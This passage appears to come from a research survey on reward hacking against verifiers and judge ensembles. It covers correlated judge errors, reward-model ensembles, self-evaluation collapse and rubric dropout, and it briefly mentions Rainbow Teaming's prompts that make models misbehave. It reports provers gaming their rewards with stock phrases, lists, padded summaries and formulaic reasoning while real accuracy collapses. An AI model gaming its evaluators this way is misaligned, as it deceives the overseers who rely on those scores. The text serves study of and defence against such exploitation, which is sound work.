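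They also measured how much players overfit to their training partners by repeating the training with different random seeds and pairing players from different runs. In one game, players earned points by tagging each other with a beam of light. On a small map, two players who had trained together earned 30.4 points between them, while players from separate runs earned 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, the loss was 72%.

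A version of PSRO that trains ten levels of players in parallel cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. A fairly small population gave most of the benefit. On the larger map, the loss was 15.6% with five levels, almost as low as with ten, and 24.6% with three. In a game where the players gathered apples and did not need to coordinate, the loss from overfitting was less than 1% even without a population.

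In a small poker game, PSRO and its parallel version won more against a set of fixed opponents than an earlier method did, but the earlier method ended up less exploitable. Training against a population can therefore make a player good against many opponents without protecting it from the opponent best able to exploit it. Rudolph and colleagues later found that well-tuned general-purpose methods did as well as PSRO, which also weakens the case for training against a population in such games.

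### When does a population need to be diverse?

AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, used a population on a much larger scale. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a league of current and past players, including exploiters whose only purpose was to find flaws in the main agents. The main agents then had to train against these exploiters. The adversaries that attacked KataGo also looked for flaws, but they came after KataGo's original training.

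Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the part of a game that depends on a single level of skill from the part in which strategies beat each other in circles. Beating the latest opponent is real progress when only skill matters, but a player needs varied opponents when there are circles. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that circles are most common at middling levels of skill, so a population needs the most variety there. Even a superhuman program can belong to a circle. For example, KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat an adversary program that beats KataGo.

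*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, which uses evolutionary search to build a varied archive of prompts that make a language model misbehave. Meta used it to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. Samvelyan's MAESTRO, a method for two-player games, keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each opponent, so that training can choose the opponent and the environment together. A verifier may likewise have a flaw that matters only on certain problems.

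More recent experiments use a population of verifiers. Suppose five verifiers each have a different flaw and the prover's reward is their average verdict. An exploit that fools only one of them earns 0.2 instead of 1. By Li and colleagues' threshold, training should make that exploit rarer once the prover's average reward is above 0.2. An exploit that fools all five still earns the full reward.

### Why shared errors survive

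Suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers, and the prover earns a reward only if all three accept. If their errors are independent, they all accept a wrong answer with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each verifier's false positives come from one flaw that all three share. That flaw alone lets through 5% of wrong answers, 50 times as many as if the verifiers' errors were independent. Adding a fourth verifier with the same flaw would barely change that figure, and training would push the prover towards the wrong answers that the flaw lets through.

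Averaging scores has the same limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρ. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the judges can overrate the answer they pick as the best of K. If v is the variance of the average error and the errors are normally distributed, the expected overrating is at most

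√(2 × v × log K)

For K = 32 and σ = 1, the bound takes these values. The last column uses a correlation that researchers have measured between real judges:

| Judges | Bound if errors are independent | Bound if their correlation is 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.65 |

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If all five judges overrate an answer by one point, their scores look the same as if the answer were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Detecting a shared error requires some outside evidence of quality, such as an exact checker.

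### Nine judges and two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, the nine were worth

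9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The average judge was wrong on 32% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on about 0.04 of the 1,000 pairs, but they were all wrong on 51.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates at each level of difficulty, and they reached about 94% on the first set, so difficult items explain little of the shortfall. Some of the human labels may be debatable, but even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

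Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

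No prover trained against this panel, so the study doesn't show how quickly one would find the shared errors. The average correlation may not show this either. Afrin and Shihab cite a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together, and a prover needs those joint failures to fool the whole panel.

### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained provers against groups of verifiers. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, with nearly the same accuracy on held-out preferences.

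The models agreed much less about answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Two models with different pretraining chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. When one model picked an answer, models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while those from other runs rated it much lower.

The researchers then compared single reward models with two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared their pretraining, while those of a pretraining ensemble did not. A larger reward model compared the summaries each picked with the starting model's summaries. It preferred the summaries picked by a single model 85.3% of the time, by a fine-tuning ensemble 87.3%, and by a pretraining ensemble 90%. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward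 models and least with pretraining ensembles.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors. A separate language model not trained on this data detected more exploitation.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five exploits that worked even on pretraining ensembles. A prover trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the human-rated answers. One trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long and copied more of the original text. One trained to be factually consistent wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. The researchers suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same way when answers are very different from their training data.

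A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a reason ensembles help. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can bring the ensemble closer to the true reward, but it can't remove an error they all make.

Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added sets of weights, and others that average several models' weights into one model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the efficient methods they knew of all combined models with the same pretraining. These methods therefore save compute by giving up variety in pretraining, the kind that helped most in the group's experiments.

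### Four evaluators and a few known answers

Language model judges show the same limit in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school math problems, with the model serving as its own evaluator. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The prover's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a prover trained with the answer key.

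With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The prover's reasoning became formulaic, either repeating the final answer or stating that no other conclusion was logical.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, the prover itself and three frozen models from other developers. Averaging this way sharply lowers the reward if even one evaluator rejects the answer. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The prover had again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

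Showing the evaluator a small number of correct answers helped more than adding the three extra evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator could see the correct answer on 10% of the problems, and slipped only slightly at 1%. Egashira and colleagues needed far more frequent exact checks, but they were dealing with a flaw that always earned the full reward.

### Dropping parts of the rubric

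A judge that works from a rubric already applies many criteria, so a developer can vary the reward without adding judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

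Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor, but it makes some answers' advantages vary more between steps than others. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gives the prover a less reliable signal than a broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism. The trick is still rewarded on average, so this is a reason to expect dropout to slow exploitation, but not to stop it.

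They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, also scored the models' answers to separate benchmark questions. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
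| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout had little effect on the best score in each run, but mainly slowed the decline that followed. On science questions, the largest model had lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. In a test on medical questions, rates from 20% to 50% did at least as well as no dropout, while 60% did slightly worse. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

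Dropout is less effective when criteria are similar. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also tested block dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a unit. The stronger judge scored block dropout higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three sizes.

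Dropout varies the criteria but keeps the same judge, so a mistake the judge makes on most criteria will usually remain in the reward. For example, GPT-4o-mini tends to credit answers that mention only a criterion's general topic, and it would still do so on the criteria that remain. Dropout also can't add anything missing from the full rubric.

### Costs and tests in training

The table compares these methods with alternating training.

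| Method | Did a prover train against it? | Result | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reward models (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Yes | Less exploitation, but shared flaws remained | Training and running five models |
| Four evaluators (Rentschler and Roberts) | Yes | Accuracy still collapsed | Four evaluations per answer |
| Known answers on 1–10% of problems (Rentschler and Roberts) | Yes | Collapse largely prevented | Obtaining the answers |
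| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Slower decline | No extra judging |
| Nine-judge vote (Kohli) | No | No clear gain over the best judge | Nine judgments per item |
| Alternating training | Yes | Exploits harder to find | Repeated training and new labels |

An ensemble requires more computation at every training step but no new labels. Alternating training can run one verifier at a time, but it requires finding and labeling that verifier's mistakes in each round. In Go, finding those mistakes took by far the larger share of resources.

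The two methods also protect against different flaws. Retraining can remove a flaw that every available verifier shares, if a prover finds it and the labels are right. An ensemble can protect against a flaw that nobody has found, but only if some of its members don't have it. Bukharin and colleagues draw on both ideas by using a second reward model to find flaws in the one being retrained.

Researchers have mostly done offline tests of more elaborate ways to combine judges. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing the best of 32 answers to math problems. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, but no rule clearly beat a plain average. Their small training experiment was inconclusive. Kohli found that established ways of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights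 were set using the correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite a more favorable study, in which a method that accounts for correlated errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two known exploits. No study in their survey tested such a method in reinforcement learning. They also found only seven studies that tested any defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

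Offline results may not hold during training, because the prover changes its answers in response to the judges. Afrin and Shihab's bound can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors are as small on the new answers as on the old ones. They warn that this condition can fail when the prover keeps training.
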